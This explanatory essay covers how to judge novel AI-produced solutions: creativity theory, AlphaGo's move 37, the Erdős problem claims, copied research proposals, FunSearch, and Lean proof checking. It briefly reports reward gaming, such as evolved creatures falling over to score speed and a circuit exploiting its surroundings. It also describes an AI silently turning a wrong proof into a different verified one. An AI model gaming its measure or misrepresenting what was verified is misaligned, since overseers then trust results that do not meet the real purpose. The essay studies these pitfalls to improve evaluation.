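# Judging novel solutions produced by AI: whether they work, whether they are lawful, whether they are good for people, and who decides

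## What machine creativity means and what there is to judge

Machine creativity is the production, by computer programs, of ideas or objects that are both new and worth having. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, where artificial intelligence is usually said to have begun, listed creativity, invention and discovery among its aims. For decades, programs mostly produced drawings, imitations of Bach and puns, along with a few circuits and molecules. AI systems now also produce proofs, engineering designs, scientific hypotheses and policy proposals that no person had suggested and that few people can readily assess. Somebody has to decide whether to believe them, build them or act on them. A *candidate* is an output that somebody has offered as a solution and nobody has yet judged.

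### What makes an idea creative

Researchers on computer creativity mostly use a definition from Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex. Her *Creativity in a Nutshell* defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are "new, surprising, and valuable". She includes steam engines and jokes as well as theories, and treats creativity as a matter of degree.

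Boden calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person or program that has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if, so far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. If a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a frayed sleeve, her idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had it four centuries ago. Programs have produced both kinds. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes a family of programs called BACON, which worked through centuries-old experimental data and arrived at Ohm's law and Kepler's third law, both already known. It also mentions a program whose design for a three-dimensional silicon chip earned a patent in the early 1980s. Psychologists care most about P-creativity, but someone deciding whether to publish or patent a result needs H-creativity. Because H-creativity can only be judged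 against the earlier work people know about, a claim of novelty means little unless it states which earlier work the result was compared with.

Boden identifies three ways of producing surprising ideas. *Combination* joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. *Exploration* stays within an existing style of thought, such as chess or a branch of chemistry. Boden calls this a conceptual space, a set of often unspoken rules that determines which results are possible. A new result found by exploration was always possible under those rules, but the thinker had not reached it before. *Transformation* changes the rules themselves. Under the rule that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms, benzene could not be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé changed that rule by letting the string close, which opened up a whole area of chemistry.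 Boden admits that the line between exploration and transformation is blurry, because even a trivial change to the rules permits something the old rules excluded.

Transformational ideas are hard to judge because they break some of the standards judges would have used to assess them. Boden cites Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying, correctly, that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands. His case doesn't show that a shocking idea is probably right, because we are more likely to remember people who were vindicated than those who were wrong.

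### Why value is in the definition

Novelty alone is easy to produce. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty letters, so a program that prints twenty letters at random will almost certainly print something that is new but of no interest to anyone. Immanuel Kant recognized this problem in 1790, when he wrote that there can be "original nonsense". "Creative" is also a word of praise, like "progress", which people use only for changes they think are for the better.

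Some philosophers still argue that the definition of creativity should not require value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) sets out their case. Their best examples are things that seem creative but are not good, such as a brilliant fraud or an ingenious instrument of torture. Berys Gaut answers that a creative thing need only be good *of its kind*, so a torture device can qualify by being effective for torture. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reply with the example of a device so elaborate that it kills its victim at once. They say it fails even as a torture device but may still be creative.

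People judging a candidate don't have to settle that argument, but Gaut's distinction is useful because a thing can do its job superbly when the job should not be done at all. Anyone who calls a solution valuable therefore always needs to say for what purpose and for which people. Boden holds that science alone cannot identify creative ideas, because value is part of what "creative" means and people set the criteria of value, so somebody has to make a social judgement. She finds these criteria fairly stable for scientific ideas and much less so for art and fashion.

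### Whether a machine can be creative at all

Many people deny that a computer could be creative, whatever it produced. Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of this view in 1843, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". On this view, the programmer put in whatever comes out and so deserves the credit. Later critics objected that a program may lack consciousness. John Searle argued that it doesn't understand the symbols it manipulates, and John Haugeland that computers don't give a damn.

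All of these objections depend on a premise about origins. Paul and Stokes defend such a premise in *Attributing Creativity*, where they argue that calling a thing creative is partly a claim about the process that made it. If you admire a pattern of stones on a beach and then learn that the waves arranged it, you may like it as much as before, but you will stop calling it creative.

Marta Halina argues that systems that learn from experience do not act only on rules that engineers wrote by hand, which somewhat weakens Lovelace's point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the last requirement left for machines to meet might be agency, meaning whether there is anyone there to praise or blame. Boden's remarks show how unsettled the question remains. In *Computer models of creativity* (2000), she told sceptical readers in passing that she agreed with them. Nine years later,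 in the longer article of the same name, she called the question currently unanswerable.

The beach example also shows why a judge can leave that question open. Learning about the waves changes the label but doesn't move the stones. Likewise, a gap in a proof or a flaw that would make a bridge collapse is there whoever or whatever produced the work. As Boden points out, people who deny creativity to computers usually grant, for the sake of argument, that the performance might match a human one, and the performance is what a judge has to assess.

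Focusing on who or what made a work can make people worse at judging it. David Cope's program Emmy composed music in the style of Bach, Chopin and others, and some people refused to listen to it at all. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and a good amateur pianist, had thought that techniques like Emmy's could not produce music of human quality. He changed his mind after playing some of its "Chopin mazurkas".

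The one good reason to consider a solution's origin is that it may help locate the faults. A team at Sussex used an evolutionary program, which varies designs at random and keeps the best, to produce an oscillator circuit. The winning circuit was a crude radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor, and its behaviour depended partly on a soldering iron that somebody had left plugged in. Anyone who knew how the circuit was produced would have reason to test it in another room, in case it depended on its surroundings.

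### Move 37

The most famous surprising output of a machine is a move in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo's designers had trained a neural network on 28.4 million moves from human professionals' games, then improved it by having it play about 100 million games against earlier versions of itself. A second network estimated each side's chances of winning, and a search procedure played out possible continuations.

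At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a familiar type of move, but farther from the edge than players normally place it. Google put the odds of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, based on AlphaGo's own calculations. A viewer in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37* describes the commentator Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, putting the stone on his demonstration board and then moving it elsewhere because he assumed that whoever entered the moves had misclicked. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reports that some observers suspected a glitch. Lee spent nearly fifteen minutes on his reply.

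AlphaGo won the game. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a running log of the match, notes that both sides had used up their two hours and gone into overtime, so people who were baffled by the move saw the result the same afternoon. AlphaGo won the match 4–1. After that, nobody could still call the move a weak player's blunder, and Google DeepMind now describes it as "pivotal and creative" and says it helped to win the game.

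The result is weak evidence that the move was good, because a player can win in spite of a bad move. In a University of Toronto interview about the match, a researcher said that it is "generally quite difficult in Go to decide which moves are decisive". The 1-in-10,000 figure measures only how surprising the move was, and a misclick might have scored just as low.

The game's result showed who was the stronger player that day, but not how good any single move was. Stronger programs later provided better evidence about move 37. The main developer of one of them, KataGo, reports in the same discussion that modern engines' evaluation of the position changes little around that move, that both players had other moves about equally good, and that Lee's answer was fine. A recent KataGo network gives the move a weight of about 25 per cent before doing any search, so a move that looked alien to professionals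 in 2016 is fairly ordinary for a current program. This is one expert's reading in a forum thread, but anyone can download KataGo and repeat the analysis. On this evidence, move 37 was a good move that people had wrongly learned to dismiss, but it probably did not win the game.

Several features of Go make a program's novel moves easier to judge. The rules are fixed, so anyone can check whether a move is legal, and players and spectators agree on what counts as winning. A game ends within hours, and a program can play it again millions of times at no risk to anyone. A machine-made proposal for allocating hospital beds is harder to judge. The people affected may want different things from it, the relevant law may be unclear, the effects may take years to show, and nobody can rerun the same winter with the old system to compare the results.

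### Five questions to ask of a candidate

When no score settles whether a solution is good, we have to split "is it good?" into several questions. Five cover most cases, and move 37 shows how easy each one is to answer in Go.

| Question | What kind of question it is | Move 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it new? | Fact, relative to a stated body of earlier work | Very unlikely by the habits of human players |
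| Does it work? | Fact, once someone has fixed the standard and the conditions | About as good as the alternatives, by KataGo's analysis |
| Does it serve the real purpose? | Choosing the purpose is a matter of value; whether the candidate serves it is fact | The purpose was to win, and everyone knew it |
| Is it lawful? | What the rules in force require, applied to the facts | Legal at a glance |
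| Is it good for people? | Value, informed by facts about the effects | Hardly arose |

"Does it work?" asks about feasibility, meaning whether people can carry out the solution with the means they have and get the promised result. This question is almost entirely factual, but setting the standard for success often involves a value judgement. A screening test that catches 95 per cent of cancers "works" only if someone has decided that missing the other 5 per cent is tolerable.

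A solution can also work by the stated measure without serving its purpose. In 1994 Karl Sims set an evolutionary program to produce simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them on their average speed over the ground for ten seconds. Some of the winners were tall, rigid creatures that fell over instead of walking, because falling briefly moved them fast enough to score well.

Whether a candidate is lawful is close to a factual question where the rules are clear, and a matter of interpretation where they aren't. The answer holds only for one place and date, and something lawful can still do harm. Informed judges may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a candidate is good for people. This question came up even in Go. Fan Hui, a professional who lost 5–0 to AlphaGo before its match with Lee Sedol, recalls in an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture that the defeat made him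 worry about the future of the game, though he later saw it as the start of a new era.

A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the others. A fraud can be new and effective, and a remedy can be excellent without being new. People who don't separate the questions tend to judge a solution by its most impressive answer and leave the other questions unanswered.

### When checking is easier than producing

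Some candidate solutions are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but confirming that 83 × 97 is a solution takes a few seconds. Formal mathematical proofs have the same property, because a machine can check them step by step. In such cases a *checker*, meaning any procedure that accepts or rejects candidates, can be much simpler than whatever produced them, and it can work without the insight needed to find them.

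The advantage depends on which claim about the candidate is being checked. Adding up the distances is enough to check that a delivery route through forty towns is shorter than 2,000 kilometres, but checking that it is the *shortest possible* route requires ruling out every other route. Move 37 was similar. A beginner could confirm that it was legal, but judging how good it was took a player or program at least as strong as AlphaGo, because the benefit of such a move lies 50 to 100 moves ahead. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone could give a real verbal explanation of it.

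In other fields, checking a solution is harder than producing one. A program can generate a new molecule in a fraction of a second, but finding out whether it is a safe medicine takes years. Boden wrote well before the current systems that computer art has the same problem. Generating transformed images is relatively easy, but it is hard to state aesthetic values clearly enough for a program to select among them. In the art programs she describes, a person chooses by eye which images to keep from each generation. Where people could write down the criteria, as in a program for locating leaks in oil pipelines, the program did the selecting.

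When a system produces more candidates, an imperfect checker accepts more bad ones. The chemist Linus Pauling said that to have good ideas you must have many, most of them wrong, and learn which to throw away. He was talking about one person's ideas, and an AI system can produce many more. If a system produces 1,000 candidates of which one is good, a checker that accepts the good one and 1 per cent of the bad ones will pass about eleven. Ten of those will be *false positives*, bad candidates that the checker accepts. If the system produces 100,000 candidates with the same proportion of good ones, there will be roughly a thousand false positives.

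## Establishing what is claimed and whether it is new

People often announce an AI's result in one sentence, such as "an AI has solved an open problem" or "the system has designed a better pump". Such a sentence contains several claims, and some may be true while others are false. The first step is to write out each claim in a form that someone could disprove. "A better pump" might become two claims: that the pump moves 40 litres a minute on less electricity than the present model, and that nobody has built or described one like it. An engineer can check the electricity use with a meter, but checking for an earlier pump requires a search through catalogues, patents and papers.

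An announcement that an AI has solved an open mathematical problem usually makes four claims: that the argument is correct, that it answers the question originally asked, that nobody had answered that question before, and that the system worked out the answer instead of finding it in print. In October 2025, several people publicly conflated these claims.

### The Erdős problems of October 2025

The mathematician Paul Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed many problems, which are scattered across disorganized sources. Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. At the end of October 2025, it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open.

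That month Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted about what the company's model GPT-5 had found on ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Bloom calling this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found references that already solved the problems. The Decoder reports that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

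Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, traced the confusion to the phrase "found a solution", which can mean finding a proof in a library or working one out. Sellke had correctly described the problems as "listed as open", but Weil called them "previously unsolved", which was false. Some of the criticism then wrongly blamed the model. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". By Bloom's account the model had supplied references, so the false claim of novelty came from a person. In their section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney describe the work as locating published solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten more. They also note that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that had already been solved,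 so finding the old answers was useful.

Later cases show more clearly that a proof can be correct without being the first. In January 2026 another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, produced proofs of several Erdős problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that one problem credited to AI, number 397, was a question from the 2012 test that China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Problem 281 also had earlier proofs, but the mathematician Terence Tao found GPT-5.2 Pro's proof "rather different", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. A new proof of an old theorem has some value, but it is a smaller claim than a new theorem.

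Whether a system worked out its answer is often a matter of degree. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom summarize Tao's view that solutions lie along a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it recombines known techniques in ways that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. Adamczewski and Bloom say it can be hard to tell where a given solution lies.

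The October episode is a poor guide to what AI systems can do now. Adamczewski and Bloom list several later results on open problems, including the disproof of the unit distance conjecture that OpenAI announced in May 2026. They also list a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which Levent Alpöge presented in July and said Claude Fable 5 had discovered. Both conjectures were famous, so specialists would very probably have known of an earlier solution.

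### The problem posed and the problem solved

A correct and original solution may still answer the wrong question. Erdős sometimes stated his problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. A system that takes careless wording literally may solve a version nobody cared about.

Even specialists' lists contain problems worded in ways that allow trivial solutions. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, rejected Vaught's conjecture, a well-known problem in logic, because of how its source stated it. The conjecture says that a certain count cannot fall strictly between two particular infinite sizes. The continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute, implies that there are no sizes in between. Anyone who assumes it can therefore immediately prove the stated version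 without addressing what makes the problem interesting.

Translation into a formal language creates the same risk. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests language models on conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, and counts a success when a model proves or disproves the formal version of a conjecture. The paper acknowledges that some formal versions are probably mistranslated and that these are probably easier to settle than correct ones. Mistranslations will therefore make up a larger share of the successes than of the list. Suppose 5 of 100 statements are mistranslated, and a system settles 3 of those 5 and 6 of the other 95. A third of its nine successes would then fail to settle the intended conjecture.

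A reviewer can easily check for this by comparing the original problem with the solved one, word for word, and asking the person who posed it, or someone who knows why it matters, whether they would accept the answer. The same check works outside mathematics. If a city asks how to reduce traffic deaths and receives a plan to reduce collisions, the plan may be good, but it doesn't answer the city's question.

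### Searching for earlier work

Searchers should first decide what to compare the idea with, such as all work published in a field up to a certain date, and record the databases and terms they use so that others can extend the search. (Patent law has its own rules about what counts as earlier work.) They should then search for the parts of the idea as well as the whole. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that ranks earlier papers by how well they match an idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application, then compares the idea with the ten closest. Searching by mechanism helps because two fields may use different names for the same method. The references in the closest paper found so far, and later papers that cite it, often lead to closer ones.

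Some earlier work is in places that researchers rarely look, as the olympiad problem shows. An AI model with a search tool can help find it, as GPT-5 did for Sawhney and Sellke, provided somebody reads each reference. It also helps to ask whoever wrote the closest paper, since they know best whether the new idea is theirs.

Failing to find an earlier solution is stronger evidence that none exists when the conjecture is famous and has been studied for half a century, because someone would probably have noticed one. *OEIS Open* reports that most of its conjectures have probably received little attention. One prolific mathematician proposed 37 per cent of its conjectures, and for 47 per cent the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence gives no links or references. If such a conjecture is listed as unsolved, it may be that nobody has tried to solve it, or that somebody has solved it and nobody has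 connected the solution to the conjecture.

The Erdős problems give some idea of how often a literature search misses earlier work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts about 60 AI contributions with little human involvement for which nobody has found comparable literature, and about 25 for which somebody found it only afterwards. Comparable literature may still turn up for some of the 60. The survey also describes a project that drew on 700 problems listed as open and counted 13 as addressed. Eight of the 13 already had published solutions, and five seemed new. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) sensibly treats its long list of results as evidence of what people claim, not as a count of open problems solved.

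If a search finds no earlier work like an idea, the idea's novelty should be left undecided. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) score research ideas against retrieved papers. If the search finds no eligible paper for an idea, they exclude the idea instead of giving it full marks.

### Copied proposals that looked new

A copied research proposal is harder to recognize than an old theorem, because the same method can appear under new names. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language technology to assume that AI-written research documents were copied and to look for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote for the study, four showcase proposals from an earlier Stanford University study, and ten showcase papers from a system called The AI Scientist.

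The experts scored each of the 50 documents from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method matches a part of one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that the document had taken much of its method from two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the researchers who wrote the supposed sources and adjusted the scores in response. After this check, 14 per cent of the documents scored 5 and 10 per cent scored 4, so 24 per cent were copied or heavily borrowed. The figure rises to 36 per cent if we include matches that Gupta and Pruthi could not confirm because they could not reach the researchers. The experts rated only two documents completely original.

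"Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", one of the Stanford proposals that copied earlier work, described a way to estimate how sure a language model is of its answers. Each step matched a step in a 2023 paper, with that paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" renamed a "resonance graph". The researchers who wrote the 2023 paper confirmed the match. The Stanford reviewers had missed it, probably because their task was to rate the proposal's novelty, not to look for a source.

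These percentages may be too high, because people told to presume copying may see too much of it. In four cases, researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the score by two points or more. The study also included no human-written proposals, so it doesn't show whether a suspicious expert would find less borrowing in those. Newer systems might do better. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026) had six experts rate five proposals from more elaborate systems, and the best two averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty. But nobody searched for copied sources, so this result has the same weakness as the Stanford reviews.

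Gupta and Pruthi also tested why software misses copies. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. When they gave a language model both the proposal and its source, it recognized the copying about 89 per cent of the time. When models had to find the source themselves through an academic search engine, the rate fell to 51 per cent for one model and 69 per cent for another. Most of the difficulty was in finding the right paper. On a smaller sample of the disguised papers, the research tool OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none. For the 12 documents experts had confirmed as copied, OpenScholar listed the true source once and Turnitin never did.

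These rates suggest that a search that finds no match may be weak evidence that a proposal is new. If 24 proposals in 100 are copies, and a search catches 60 per cent of the copies without flagging any originals, about 86 proposals pass and about ten of those are copies. A proposal that passes therefore still has roughly a one-in-nine chance of being a copy. If the search catches only one copy in twelve, 98 proposals pass and 22 of them are copies, so passing the search lowers the chance that a proposal is a copy only from 24 per cent to about 22 per cent.

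### Are machine ideas rated more novel?

Many organizations skip the search and ask people how novel an idea seems. Studies that compare human and machine ideas this way have reached opposite conclusions.

For *The Crowdless Future?*, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues ran a public challenge for business ideas in the circular economy, which aims to reuse materials instead of throwing them away. Three hundred evaluators each rated 13 of the 234 entries, some from people around the world and others from GPT-4. They found the human ideas more novel, especially among the most novel entries, and the GPT-4 ideas more valuable. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared human and GPT-4 ideas for products that would sell to college students for under $50. The human ideas scored slightly higher for novelty, at 40.6 per cent against 36.7 per cent,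 but GPT-4's were seven times as likely to be among the tenth that customers most wanted to buy.

The Stanford researchers found that experts rated AI research proposals as more novel than human ones before anyone had tried the proposals out. Terwiesch and colleagues describe a study by Joosten and others in which ChatGPT's packaging ideas beat those of professionals.

| Study | Human ideas from | Raters | Rated more novel |
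|---|---|---|---|
| Boussioux and colleagues | An international crowd | 300 evaluators | Human |
| Terwiesch and colleagues | A product design course | Potential customers | Human, slightly |
| Stanford | Researchers, one idea each | Expert researchers | AI |
| Joosten and others | Packaging professionals | One expert | AI |

Selection explains part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Stanford system generated and filtered a very large number of ideas, while each researcher contributed one. The comparison tests the whole system fairly, but it doesn't show that a typical AI idea is more novel than a typical human one. Instructions also affect novelty. Boussioux and colleagues made GPT-4's ideas more novel, without making them less valuable, by telling it to make each solution different from the ones before.

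The raters also judged novelty against different things. A customer compares a gadget with the products she has seen in shops, and a researcher compares a proposal with the papers he remembers. Neither checks all earlier work, and Gupta and Pruthi's experts later gave two of the four showcase proposals from the Stanford study a 4 or 5 for overlap with existing work. These studies measure how new an idea seems to particular people, so they don't show whether machines or humans have newer ideas in general.

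### How little experts agree

Experts' ratings of the same proposal also vary a great deal. To get a human baseline for AI judges, Yu and colleagues reanalysed ratings of 98 proposals from the Stanford study, half written by humans and half by AI. The proposals had 228 ratings in total, and most had only two. Yu and colleagues randomly split each proposal's ratings into two halves, averaged each half, and measured how closely the two sets of averages agreed in ranking the proposals. Over 2,000 random splits, the average correlation was 0.262 for novelty and 0.123 for feasibility, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

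Since most halves held a single rating, 0.262 is roughly the correlation between two experts' scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, two experts with that correlation will agree on which of two proposals is more novel about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Averaging more ratings makes the result more reliable, because individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much. If the correlation between single ratings is *r*, the expected correlation between the averages of two panels of *k* people each is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.262 and *k* = 2, this gives 0.415, the adjusted figure that Yu and colleagues report. Their 95 per cent interval runs from 0.113 to 0.605, so the amount of disagreement is itself uncertain. Panels of three would reach about 0.52, and reaching 0.8 would take about a dozen experts per panel.

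A panel of two or three can therefore reject an idea that everybody recognizes, but its scores can't rank candidates that are close together. If it scores one proposal half a point above another, a second panel might well reverse the order. It is better to ask each expert to name the closest earlier work they know of and say what the candidate adds to it. Other people can then look up that work and check the comparison, as Gupta and Pruthi's readers can, which they couldn't do with a score alone.

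### Many ideas that are nearly the same idea

An AI's ideas can duplicate each other as well as earlier human work. Each of 300 proposals may look new when read on its own, even if most of them are variations on a few themes.

The system that Gupta and Pruthi borrowed from the Stanford study produced mostly near-duplicates. When it generated 500 ideas on a topic, 138 remained after the software removed near-duplicates. When it generated 4,000, only about 200 remained. Even after this filtering, the titles of the AI proposals were only about three-quarters as spread out as the titles of human papers on the same topics.

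In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measure sameness with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct ideas in a set. They describe each idea as a combination of three building blocks from a list of 273, and calculate the similarity of each pair from the blocks they share. The similarity is 0 if two ideas share no blocks, 0.2 if they share one, 0.5 if they share two and 1 if they share all three. The eigenvalues λᵢ of the table of similarities, scaled to add up to 1, show how the set divides into independent themes, and the score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ). For 300 ideas, it ranges from 1, when all are identical, to 300, when no two share a block. Ten unrelated ideas, each repeated 30 times, would score 10.

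Terwiesch and colleagues found less variety in AI ideas than in human ideas in their own data and in all three earlier studies they reanalysed. Newer models produced more variety than older ones, but still less than people did. Pooling ideas from several companies' models brought the variety almost up to the human level, as did assigning the model random personas or design constraints. Coverage also kept improving as the number of ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, though the models rarely reached some areas that people had explored.

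Anyone judging a large batch of ideas should group near-duplicates before reading closely, and compare one idea from each group with the earlier literature. Otherwise reviewers spend most of their time on repeats and may mistake repetition for support. If 200 outputs contain the same design, they aren't 200 independent reasons to believe in it, because a single tendency of the model could have produced them all. Artiles and colleagues also cite evidence that different models return to the same familiar concepts, so a company that asks a popular model for an original product may get much the same idea as its competitors.

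## Checking proofs and programs by machine

The easiest solutions to judge are those a machine can accept or reject without anyone understanding how they work. They include programs that build an object whose quality a computer can measure, and proofs written in a language that a computer can check line by line. An AI system can make any number of guesses, because the checker rejects the bad ones. People still have to make sure the checker tests what they care about.

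### Guess, run, score, repeat

In December 2023, Google DeepMind described FunSearch, a system that searches for programs, in *Nature*. It pairs a language model, which is often wrong, with an evaluator that runs the programs the model writes. One problem it worked on uses the 3⁸ = 6,561 points in eight dimensions whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A *cap set* is a set of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set had 496 points.

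FunSearch doesn't write out the points. It looks for a short program that picks them, in a loop:

1. A person writes the evaluator and a skeleton program with one function left blank. For cap sets, the blank function gives each point a priority. The skeleton takes the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line.
2. The system picks two high-scoring earlier versions of the function, shows them to the language model with the better one last, and asks for the next version.
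3. It runs the new version and discards it if it crashes or takes too long.
4. It scores a working version by the number of points in the resulting set, and stores the version with its score.
5. It goes back to step 2. To avoid getting stuck on one idea, it keeps several separate populations of programs, and from time to time it restarts the weaker half from the best programs in the stronger half.

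FunSearch found a set of 512 points this way. The set is easy to check because any two points determine the third point on their line. A computer can work out the third point for each of the 130,816 pairs and confirm that it isn't in the set. This takes a moment, but as with the delivery route, it doesn't show that nothing better exists.

FunSearch also produced rules for bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes, as they arrive, into as few containers as possible. Its rules beat two standard ones on the test data. The score is weaker evidence here because the evaluator can try only a sample of the possible lists of items. A rule that does well on the sample might do worse on a particular warehouse's orders. Ordinary software tests have the same limit, since passing 200 tests shows only that a program gave the right answer for those 200 inputs.

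AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs the same loop on larger programs. FunSearch rewrites one short function, while AlphaEvolve edits files hundreds of lines long. AlphaEvolve can also optimize for several scores at once, and it runs quick tests first to discard poor candidates early. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The standard method uses 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, uses 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 and works for complex numbers.

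A scheme like this is correct if 4,096 coefficients are all exactly right. The search uses decimal approximations, and accuracy to nine decimal places is not enough. AlphaEvolve rounded its numbers to whole numbers and halves so that the final check could be exact. An evaluator that allowed some error could accept schemes that are close but incorrect.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

Most theorems, such as the one that there are infinitely many primes, can't be settled by running a program and scoring the result, so someone has to check a proof. A *proof assistant* is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. OpenAI uses one called Lean for its results. The writer states a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Readers have to trust the kernel rather than whoever wrote the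 proof, and the kernel is small enough for specialists to inspect and for other programmers to rebuild from scratch.

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions used. This is a stronger guarantee of correctness than a human referee can usually give, and it holds even for proofs too long for any referee to finish reading. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. Readers can believe the theorem without reading those lines because the statement is short: if *n* is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*.

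The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what people meant, so it will accept a correct proof of a mistranslated conjecture. *OEIS Open* acknowledges this risk. Anyone who reads a statement will notice "prime" in place of "odd", but mistakes in definitions are harder to spot.

Bastounis and colleagues give essentially the following example. Let *n* be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, counting 0 as natural, and let *r* = 1/(*n* + 1). Every natural number is itself plus 0, so no such *n* exists, and in ordinary mathematics the definition fails, as does any claim about *n*. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore takes *n* to be 0 and *r* to be 1, and accepts a proof that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The formula is true of the number 1, but the original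 text never validly defined *r*.

The same problem arises when people use a proof assistant to verify software. A proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, which no number of tests can do. But if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

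In spring 2026, as Bastounis and colleagues recount, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users then looked at the files. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta reported formalising 56 per cent of the target statements, and he couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results proved in the algebraic geometry folder were exactly those already in Mathlib, the public library of Lean mathematics. These are comments by individual users on parts of the project, not a full audit. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly by using other AI systems.

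Bastounis and colleagues also argue that the problem has no complete solution. They show that no algorithm can decide, for every definition of the kind in their example, whether it picks out a number. This would remain impossible even with a way to solve the halting problem, Alan Turing's example of a question that no program can answer in every case. They conclude that a translator that always preserves meaning must sometimes refuse to translate, and that no AI system can always determine when to do so.

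The theorem is about the set of all possible texts and implies little about any particular one. No program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers regularly prove that particular programs do. Similarly, a mathematician can often confirm that the definitions in one paper make sense. Meta's textbooks failed for more ordinary reasons, and people found the errors by reading the files.

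### A wrong proof that became a right one

In *autoformalisation*, an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. The system may translate a theorem's statement faithfully but not its proof. Bastounis and colleagues show this with a theorem that a school pupil could check, which says that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

They wrote a deliberately wrong proof. It claims that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative for every x ≥ −1. Both claims fail at x = 0, where the formula gives −1 although p(0) = 1, and the factor x − 1 is negative. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square is never negative and x + 1 is nonnegative when x ≥ −1, so p(x) is nonnegative there and the theorem is true.

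They then gave the incorrect proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation. Someone told only that "the proof has been verified in Lean" would believe the original written proof, which is wrong.

The same thing can happen when the written proof is correct. In another example, the written proof first rotates a symmetric matrix into a simpler form and then shows that a certain sum can't be negative. The Lean version skips the rotation and shows directly that the sum consists of squares, so Lean has checked a different proof from the written one.

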